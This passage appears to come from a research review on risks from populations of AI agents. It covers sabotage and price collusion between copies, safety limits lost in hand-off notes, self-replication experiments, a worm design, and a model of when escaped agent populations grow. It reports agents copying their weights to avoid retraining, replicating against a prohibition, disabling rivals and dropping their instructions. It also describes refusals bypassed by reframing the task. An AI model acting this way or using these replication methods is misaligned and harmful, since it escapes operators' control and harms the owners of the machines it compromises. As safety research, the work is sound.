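|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A works alone** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores one point more by working alone, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both work alone and score 2 each, although they could have scored 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it applies even if A and B have identical weights.

The two copies have different goals of the same kind, since each copy's instruction concerns its own score. Hammond and colleagues make this distinction with the example of a prize. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win prefer different outcomes, while two teammates who win or lose together prefer the same outcome.

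Helping is worthwhile under some conditions. The helper loses an amount *c* and the other copy gains an amount *b*, here 1 and 3.

- **The operator rewards the total score.** Each act of help then adds b − c, or 2 points, to a number that both copies are trying to raise.
- **The copies will probably meet again.** If A stops helping for good once B refuses, B gains 1 point by refusing and loses 2 in every later round. Helping pays if the chance of another round is always at least c/b, or one third.
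- **Helping costs nothing.** An agent that already expects to fail its own task has no points to lose.
- **The copies usually choose alike.** If they make the same choice with probability q, a copy that helps can expect 1 + 3q points and one that works alone 5 − 3q. Helping comes out ahead when q is above two thirds.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself. Hammond and colleagues explain that some decision theorists think the agent should reason that the copy will probably choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. Others reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so it should still take the extra point it gets by not cooperating.

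In practice, similarity has not been enough to make agents cooperate. Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Similarity makes the lopsided outcomes in the table unlikely, but the copies could still end up with either 4 points each or 2.

Short-lived instances are also less likely to meet again. An agent that will stop running within the hour has little to lose from a bad reputation, unless its operator or successors track its behavior.

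### Copies that fight

Copies of an agent can not only refuse to help each other but also sabotage each other. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work.

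Newer models were much better at making peace. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one instance had locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Infighting may therefore not keep groups of future agents weak.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losers then accepted the winner's version and gave up their assigned job. This was a sensible way to end a fight, but it is also a small example of premise 4, because the agents followed their own agreement instead of their instructions.

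### How an aim changes from note to note

Even when instances start with a common aim, short-lived ones have to pass their work on, usually as a summary. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much these handovers lose. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. That is enough space for the rules, because even the weakest model tested won almost every time when given a note written by the designer.

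All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, a chain had got about as far as the single agent did in four lives. The loss came mainly from agents writing summaries of summaries. In the worlds with the greatest loss, letting each writer consult the full record recovered 70–82% of what was lost, with notes no longer than before. Replacing the agent did no harm in itself, since the loss disappeared when each newcomer received the full record.

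Liu tested knowledge, but an aim is often easier to pass on because it may fit in one sentence. The conditions attached to it are more easily lost. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up office tasks in which an action was forbidden until a missing approval arrived. One agent reviewed the case and correctly identified the problem. Another agent then acted on a hand-off note describing the case, without seeing the full policy.

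When the note contained the whole requirement, no agent broke it. After repeated compression, 97.2% of notes no longer presented the requirement as binding, and agents chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. Among notes that left the approval for someone to deal with later, fewer (76.7%) stopped presenting the requirement as binding, but agents chose a forbidden action more often (60.8%). In one example, the note still mentioned that a security approval was missing but described it as a formality, so the next agent tried to send the document.

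Sun and colleagues chose kinds of hand-off that might weaken a requirement, so these are not everyday rates. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build other AI agents, provides a more ordinary figure. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had a detail that its sub-agent needed but didn't pass it on. If each hand-off had a 10% chance of dropping a particular condition, and nothing restored it, the condition would survive ten hand-offs 35% of the time.

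In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the task was passed on, but the restriction on it lost its effect. A long chain of instances might therefore keep pursuing its operator's goal after losing the limits that made the goal acceptable, even if no instance decided to drop them. This is conjecture, because neither Liu nor Sun and colleagues tracked a goal through the hundreds of instances that long-term operation would involve.

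Drift would also damage an aim the agents had adopted against their operator's wishes. But they could largely avoid drift by copying the important sentences in their notes word for word, and an aim that comes from training doesn't depend on notes.

### A team with one employer

Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of agents fail. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In *conflict*, agents with different objectives end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as price-fixing.

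Agents can fail to coordinate even when they all have good intentions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones. The first learned to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the second learned to move left. Together, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for a subtler failure by comparing a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost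 of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to lower the cost.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, and the gap varied widely by model. It was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 36 for Opus 4.7, about 35 for Opus 4.6, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from the team's results on another task.

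Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it endangered patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Statistical adjustment for these behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, so the three behaviours account for about 84% of the original gap.

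That figure may be too high, because the AI that recorded the behaviours from the transcripts knew how safe each program had turned out to be, which could have influenced what it found. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. So diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis results but probably not a general law of agent teams.

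Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone.

None of these agents had a harmful aim. The manager divided the operator's goal into eight pieces, none of which covered the safety of the whole program. A group with a harmful project would presumably have the same difficulty, since someone also has to check that the pieces of an attack work together.

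### One agent for each user

Agents that work for different people have less reason to cooperate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five models in 77 scenarios, in which the users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code before a deadline. The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings.

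The gap was largest for the computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the budget could not cover all the jobs. Teams whose members could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result with Anthropic's Opus 5 and 12% with its Sonnet 5. The coordinators achieved 64% and 32%, and teams without messages achieved 7% and 2%.

Conflicting interests explain only some of this. The larger teams often failed because their members did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's prompt only 47–67% of the time when the order was placed. When the failed runs were repeated with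 a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 runs and 62% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when they were repeated without the rule.

The coordinator also had an advantage unrelated to aims, because it saw all the requests in one place. In the clinic, most of the models' teams came much closer to the coordinator's performance when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. With stricter booking instructions, the Opus 5 team did better than the coordinator, successfully booking 95% of urgent patients compared with 84%.

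Agents treated their peers very differently depending on the model. In the budget setting, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. An AI judged whether there was consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so treating one user unfairly could benefit the group. Whether copies of a model cooperate evidently depends on the model, so developers would have to measure it for each one.

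### When the agents cooperate too well

Copies can also find a common interest that harms everyone else. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

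Far simpler programs may already have learned to collude without being told to. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began adopting price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28% where two stations competed with each other. The algorithms apparently learned that undercutting a rival was unprofitable.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of process *agentic alignment drift*. In their account, agents that each pass a safety check on their own can settle into collusion through repeated interaction. The price-matching agents are a better example of this than the agents with the private channel, because a well-behaved sales agent would refuse to fix prices, as an honest employee would. Each price-matching agent only looked at public prices and responded sensibly, yet customers still paid too much.

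### Does the harm need a common goal?

Ben Bariach and Harry Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that a group of well-aligned agents, meaning agents that act in accordance with human values, is not necessarily well aligned itself. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten carry on and return with a full catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time.

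The story illustrates another of their points well, that agents which observe limits may lose out to agents which don't. But it doesn't show that a group of only well-behaved agents can go wrong, because ten of the captains behaved badly from the start. The sepsis experiment is better evidence for that, since the same model made much safer choices when working alone.

A group of agents can therefore cause serious local harm without deliberately pursuing a common goal. They can overwhelm a shared system because they all make the same reasonable-looking choice, or release a dangerous program because each has left the checking to another. It makes little difference to the victims whether the agents intended the result. Premise 4 is thus stronger than it needs to be to show that such harm is possible.

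To operate beyond oversight for months, however, agents would have to find new machines, replace lost instances and hide from administrators. Agents that merely make the same mistake will not do this, because it requires many instances to keep working toward one outcome, even after their original tasks have ended and their operator wants them to stop.

An operator is unlikely to give agents such an aim unless the operator is malicious. Separate rewards would stop coinciding once the tasks were over, and the agents would have to pass an agreement to every new instance through a channel the defenders had not found. Training is the most worrying source, because each new copy would start with the aim. But the aim would have to concern the group's survival or some other common outcome. If each copy cared only about its own survival, the copies would have the same conflict as A and B, and might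 fight over the same machines.

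## Can agents copy themselves without human help?

An AI agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy itself to another machine without human help, at least if someone tells it to and the other machine is poorly protected. Nobody has yet shown that such copies can last long when people are trying to remove them.

### What a working copy needs

The program that runs an agent's loop and the prompt are small and take seconds to copy. The model is much harder to move, and a new copy needs four things:

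- **Computing power.** The agent has to find a machine with enough memory for the model, and usually with GPUs, the expensive chips that run large models at a useful speed. It can rent one, if it has money, or break into one.
- **The weights.** The agent can copy them from the machine it is running on or download them from a public site.
- **A working installation.** It has to install the software that runs the model, load the weights, start the loop and fix whatever goes wrong.
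- **Upkeep.** The copy has to survive restarts, unpaid bills and suspicious administrators.

For self-replication in the strict sense, the copy must then be able to copy itself too. An agent that succeeds at each of the four parts half the time will complete all four in a row only about 6% of the time, so being fairly good at each part is not enough.

An agent that can copy itself might never try to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's ability to replicate from its inclination to do so. An experiment that instructs the agent to copy itself measures only ability, so a test of inclination has to leave that instruction out. The distinction matters less if a person wants the agent to replicate, since a criminal, for example, can simply instruct it to.

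### What an agent on a closed model could run

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. An agent built on one of these models sends text to the company and gets text back. It can read the files on the computer where its loop runs, but the weights are not stored there, so it cannot copy the model.

An agent could break into the developer's servers and take its own weights. It would then have to find hardware that can run them, and Air and colleagues note that the most capable models may need specialised equipment. It could also leave the weights where they are and start extra instances on the developer's machines. METR studied this possibility with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in 2026 that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small unauthorised deployments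 of this kind. The developer can switch off such instances, but only after it notices them.

The easiest option is probably to install an open-weight model instead. The new agent would not really be a copy, because it would have different weights and skills, and perhaps different tendencies. The old agent can pass on its aim in the prompt, but an aim that came from the closed model's training would not transfer.

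### Early tests of ability

In 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. By 2025, they had found that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. Air and colleagues report that one of these systems, running on the fairly small open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded 70% of the time. But the researchers gave the agent direct access to the target machine, so it did not have to obtain any computing power. Its task was mostly installation, which engineers do routinely from published instructions.

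RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, tested more of the steps an agent needs to copy itself, but only separately. Its 20 task families cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families with ten attempts at each task. This is a generous standard, since an agent that succeeds on only about 7% of attempts would reach it.

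*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, counts the Fudan work as weak evidence that models can replicate on their own and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. The two results conflict less than this suggests, because agents could already install a model on a machine they were given but were unreliable at several of the steps needed before and after that. The review is right that neither study showed sustained replication despite realistic obstacles.

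Agents were also quickly getting better at copying themselves. Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute saw no agent try to replicate spontaneously in these tests.

### Copying without an instruction

Some agents have tried to copy themselves when researchers gave them a reason to. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after it was trained on documents saying Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the comparison group, the rate was 0.5%.

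*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models under more ordinary conditions, with ten trials per model in each setting. The agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed by software that can start and stop copies of a service. Its instructions never mentioned replication. In one setting, requests came in faster than the agent could handle, and it had to bring its workload back to a healthy level. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over the ten trials and never made more than the task needed. Qwen-2.5-72B made 66 copies, with too many in every trial.

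In the other setting, the agent was supposed to keep its service available while an automated process kept removing copies of that service. This time Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials, while Qwen-2.5-72B never did. Evidently, we can't infer much about what a model will do in one situation from its restraint in another.

Few agents dealt with the removals effectively. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most kept adding copies to the group that the process was shutting down, when they needed to start a separate one. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies, more than any other model, but started a separate group in only two of ten trials.

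Zhang and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The agents had orders to keep a service running and a command for adding copies to it, and a human engineer would have added copies too. The closed models also stayed on their companies' servers, so a "copy" of Claude was only another instance of the agent loop. What the agents did was closer to starting sub-agents with permission than to self-replication.

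A variant of the first setting is better evidence of whether agents are inclined to copy themselves, because it forbade them to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under this rule, and OpenAI's o4-mini made them in two trials out of ten. But Qwen3-32B still copied itself in nine trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in all ten, although Zhang and colleagues write in the paper's text that the Claude models complied perfectly. When they added a threat to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They interpret this as a concerning tendency toward self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

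SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that agents also released self-copying software against rivals in an Anthropic experiment where three instances were rewriting the same program. Using such software against a rival is different from trying to make more copies of oneself.

### A copy that makes another copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested hacking and self-copying together. They placed an agent on one machine and a website with a security flaw on another. They used a single prompt to tell the agent to get into the second machine and set up a full copy of the model and its program there. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

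Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. It produced a working copy in nine of the other 47. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
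| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |

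Most models were better at breaking into these machines than at copying themselves onto them. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but set up a working copy in only two. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control in 30 of its 47 runs, but in half of those it never started the sub-agent meant to do the copying. Whenever it did transfer the weights, it went on to set up a working copy. These failures were due more to poor organisation than to a lack of hacking skill, and a better program around the model might fix many of them.

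The table is less useful for comparing open and closed models. Each Claude or GPT agent did the whole job itself, while the Qwen agents had to hand over to a sub-agent halfway, and the two groups used different software. Qwen3.6-27B may therefore not really be level with GPT-5.4. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, which took only nine months, is more reliable because both models did the same task in the same way.

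To test whether the copies could also replicate, Air and colleagues saved successful ones and gave them new targets. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. Multiplying the three rates gives roughly a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding against all three targets with one attempt at each. A copy that can keep trying has much better odds, provided nobody notices the failures.

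The researchers also tested a full chain of copies outside this set-up. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. The agent copied itself to the American machine, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no person intervened until the researchers ended it. A single successful run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

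### How far this is from the open internet

Air and colleagues deliberately made the targets easy. Each machine had one easily exploited flaw and a login stored where the agent could find it. Nobody was defending the machines, and they had none of the firewalls or intrusion alarms that a company would normally have. The prompt also told the agent which machine to attack and instructed it to replicate, so the experiment provides no evidence that agents are inclined to copy themselves.

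Every target also had suitable GPUs, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding machines with such GPUs that an agent can reach and break into. They did not test this step.

Size is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving that much data through a monitored network would look suspicious. One considered replication currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move files this large, and that their own agents transferred the weights by several methods. Both points seem right. The transfer would probably stand out at a dental practice but much less at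 an AI company, which would also have the GPUs a copy needs to run.

Refusals offered some protection but were unreliable. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third. Describing the task as a safety evaluation or a hacking contest could get around the refusals. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safety training.

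### Spreading to smaller machines

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a way around the shortage of GPUs. The worm installs its model only on machines that can run it. On weaker machines, it installs just the small program, which sends its questions to an infected machine with a GPU. The worm doesn't need an account with an AI company, so no provider can cut it off.

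The researchers released the agent 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest line of copies reached seven generations. The model was small enough to run on a single GPU, and earlier evaluators had dismissed models of that size as too weak to be a serious replication threat. Guan and colleagues think such models reason well enough but know too little, so they built an elaborate program to supply technical information when the model needed it.

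This strongly supports the claim that replication doesn't require general intelligence, although people supplied some of what the model lacked and planted common weaknesses in the machines. The researchers deliberately didn't make the worm hide, so its week on the network doesn't show how long it would last where people were looking for it. The copies on weaker machines can do nothing if defenders clean up all the machines with GPUs.

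The most recent experiment used cheap household devices instead of GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe work at Anthropic in which they split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes. At that speed, setting up one new copy would take 71 to 150 hours, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic实验显示AI模型具备受控自复制能力，小模型2026年底能力预测引关注* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Whether such a slow system could spread faster than people removed it is a separate question.

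Zhou and Freeman then tested the spreading itself on eight simulated Android devices. GLM 5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Saxton (2026) points out in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers treat this result as an upper bound because the devices accepted commands without a password. The researchers had also prepared the first device in advance.

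Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that this was not self-replication, because the model in control was running somewhere else. They are correct by the strict definition. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* explains that GLM 5.2 was spreading a separate, much smaller 8-billion-parameter model. To self-replicate, the small model would have to spread itself. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when doing them in sequence.

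The study is more informative about installation, which had been a weak point. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Notes from earlier copies about problems they had met raised the success rate from 45% to as much as 84%, so written records help with replication as they do with other long tasks.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM 5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. They base this on a general index of model ability, but a small model could match GLM 5.2's score without being as good at replicating. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

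### Why company rules now give replication less weight

While these results were getting stronger, the two companies with the best-known safety frameworks were giving replication lower priority. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model's abilities require. It originally named autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3, a demanding level of protection. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" in 2024, on the view that the ability alone did not require ASL-3. Version 3.0, from 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from its tracked categories, which can delay a release, to its research categories. These cannot delay a release and cover abilities that could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking.

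Copying files and installing software are ordinary skills, and an agent that has them is arguably dangerous mainly if it can also break into well-protected machines or obtain its own weights. A company can test for the hacking skill and guard the weights directly. Holding back one closed model also doesn't stop anyone from instructing open-weight models, which are already available to download, to spread.

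But the Palisade results are a reason not to treat replication as a minor matter for closed models. Opus 4.6 succeeded more than four times as often at installing Qwen3.5-122B as Qwen3.5-122B did at installing itself, so a closed model could be better at spreading an open model even though its own weights stay on its developer's servers. Its success rate was also five times that of the version released three months earlier. If a model's ability to replicate cannot delay its release, a company could measure a jump like that and have no rule requiring it to respond.

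## When would a population of agents grow instead of dying out?

A population of agents grows only if it gains members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka model the conditions under which this happens. They count an AI system as a new member only when it is running and can help add more members, so copying the weights onto a machine doesn't by itself enlarge the population.

### Agents that work separately

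Suppose that each unit tries on its own to add new ones. Three numbers then decide what happens:

- *q* is the chance that one unit's attempt succeeds.
- *κ* (kappa) is the average number of new units that a success brings.
- *μ* (mu) is the share of its units that the population loses in the time one attempt takes.

In that time, a population of N units gains κqN on average and loses μN, so it grows only if

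κq > μ

A population's size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because the number of agents multiplies gains and losses equally. If a population of ten agents is shrinking, ten thousand of the same agents will shrink at the same percentage rate.

In the Palisade experiment, copies of one model succeeded 6% of the time against their third target. If each success adds one copy, a hundred copies gain six on average per round of attempts, so the population grows only if it loses fewer than six per round.

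How demanding that is depends on how long a round takes. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. They conclude that copies could appear faster than people could remove them. Their comparison leaves out failed attempts, but including them doesn't reverse the result. At one attempt an hour and a 6% success rate, each unit would produce a new copy about every 17 hours. If detection were the only cause of loss, the population would lose roughly 0.3% of its units an hour and double about every 12 hours.

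The two figures shouldn't really be combined, though. The 6% comes from easy, undefended targets, while the ten days come from real companies, whose intruders mostly didn't need to run a large language model on the victim's hardware. On a real network, the agent would succeed less often, and administrators would probably notice it sooner.

### Agents that work together

In the other version of the model, all N units collaborate on one attempt at a time, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success lets every member add κ units, so the population gains κN. It grows on average if κp(N) > μ, or

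p(N) > μ/κ

This resembles the earlier condition, except that the chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the population. A population below the *critical population size* fails too often to replace its losses, so it shrinks and becomes even less likely to succeed. Above that size, it succeeds often enough to grow, which makes further success more likely.

Ecologists call this pattern, in which a group below some size cannot sustain itself, the strong Allee effect. In 1932, Warder Allee and a colleague found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The Allee effect is weak when animals do better in larger groups but small groups can still sustain themselves.

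If there is a threshold of this kind, a handful of escaped agents would die out. Biologists have studied similar thresholds as a way to contain gene-edited species. But a threshold also makes small tests misleading. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds that every population it tests would shrink, but a population of more than about 463 would grow. They want developers to increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled conditions, and to estimate the threshold again for each new model.

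Calculating the threshold requires a formula for p(N). Crawley and Tanaka treat the job of adding units as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, and make three assumptions:

1. Each further step the agents look ahead solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail.
2. Each further step multiplies the work by the number of options, B.
3. The useful work a population can do is proportional to N, because its members search different branches and share what they find.

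By assumption 1, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the depth of the search. By assumptions 2 and 3, that depth grows only with the logarithm of N. Combining them gives

1 − p(N) = (1 − p<sub>ref</sub>) × (N/N<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

Here p<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate at a tested population size, N<sub>ref</sub>. The exponent β (beta), which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, measures how much extra members help. β equals ρ/ln B, where ρ (rho) is the rate at which failures decline with depth. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2<sup>−β</sup>, so with β = 0.05, doubling removes only about 3.4% of failures.

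At the critical size, p(N) equals μ/κ. Substituting this and solving for N gives

N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub> × [(1 − p<sub>ref</sub>) / (1 − μ/κ)]<sup>1/β</sup>

If μ is at least as large as κ, there is no solution, because losses would match or exceed gains even if every attempt succeeded. If p<sub>ref</sub> is already above μ/κ, the tested population is growing.

### Fifty-five agents or fifty thousand

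In a hypothetical population, a success adds two units per member (κ = 2) and a fifth of the units disappear during each attempt (μ = 0.2). The population needs a success rate of 0.2/2, or 10%, to hold its size. If ten agents succeed 2% of the time, the term in square brackets is 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089.

With β = 0.05, the exponent 1/β is 20, and the threshold is 10 × 1.089<sup>20</sup>, or about 55 agents. With β = 0.01, the exponent is 100 and the threshold is about 50,000. A company can easily run 55 agents by accident, but 50,000 is five times the number OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. The model's practical implications therefore depend almost entirely on β, which hardly anyone has measured.

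The most relevant figures that Crawley and Tanaka found come from OpenAI, which tested 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro. In this benchmark, agents write working exploits for known software flaws. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the made-up population, those values would put the threshold between about 34 and 300 agents. But each fit rests on three data points, and OpenAI published neither the number of trials nor the margin of error. On a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.11 and 0.33, so a value from one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

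Much larger groups have worked on ordinary software. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours, with no central agent directing them. On five of the hardest tasks in their benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of these programs, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024.

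If we treat the share of tests passed as a success rate, these results imply a β of about 0.026 for the five tasks and 0.056 for pandoc, which is close to the range for exploits. But the gain was uneven. On the five tasks, β was about 0.008 between one and eight agents, 0.055 between eight and 32, and 0.023 between 32 and 128. With these values, the threshold in the example is about 300,000, 47 and 400, respectively. Treating test scores as success rates is also a problem because a half-finished program passes some tests, while a half-finished break-in adds no units.

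None of these experiments measured how the number of agents affects their success at adding more, which the model requires. Running such an experiment in isolation would be expensive but possible, and testing a few population sizes between ten and a thousand would teach us far more than refining the theory further.

Better models may not lower the threshold as simply as Crawley and Tanaka suggest, because their analysis keeps β fixed while each agent's ability rises. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of training agents with collective rewards, notes in its review of earlier work that coordination helps less as the single agent gets stronger. If a new model raised the success rate of ten agents from 2% to 5% but lowered β from 0.05 to 0.03, the threshold would rise from 55 to about 61. Agents could eventually become good enough for a population of any size to grow.

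### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that machines never run out, that a larger population does not lose a larger share of its members, and that each success adds units in proportion to N. The table shows how changing the example affects the threshold. In the row with limited machines, new units per member fall in proportion to the share of machines already taken.

| Change to the example | Threshold if β = 0.05 | Threshold if β = 0.01 |
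|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 50,000 |
| Ten agents succeed 5% of the time, not 2% | 30 | 2,200 |
| The population loses 40% per attempt, not 20% | 580 | 6.5 billion |
| Only 100,000 machines are available | 55, but growth stops near 73,000 | No size is enough |
| A success adds two units in total | No size is enough | No size is enough |

The last row is the most damaging to the theory. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a success that every agent can use, such as finding a flaw that many machines share. Something like this happened in July 2026, when one agent found a way to get private files out of Hugging Face and hundreds of others joined in. But a password to a single GPU server adds one server, whether ten agents or ten thousand helped find it. In that case, gains stay roughly fixed while losses grow with the population. A large group could split into teams that attack different machines,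 but its growth would then depend on how good each team was, and adding more teams would not help.

Scarcity probably matters early too, because few machines can run a capable model. The best evidence is the worm that Guan and colleagues released on 33 machines. With nobody removing copies, the growth model predicts that the spread will keep accelerating until targets become scarce. The worm spread at a roughly steady pace, then slowed as fewer machines remained and those left were difficult to infect. Only five of the 33 were meant to have GPUs, and the researchers supplied computing power for all the copies from a shared pool, so a real worm might have spread more slowly. This setup skipped the step of installing the model on a GPU machine. In a separate test, the worm did this and started a copy in 69% of 32 attempts. Each copy on a weaker machine can attack new targets, but it also adds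 to the queue for the GPUs the worm already has.

Coordination can also become a bottleneck. Crawley and Tanaka consider a case where useful work peaks at 1,500 units because members get in one another's way. The population in their earlier example then grows only if it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. They point out that a population could avoid the upper limit by leaving some members idle.

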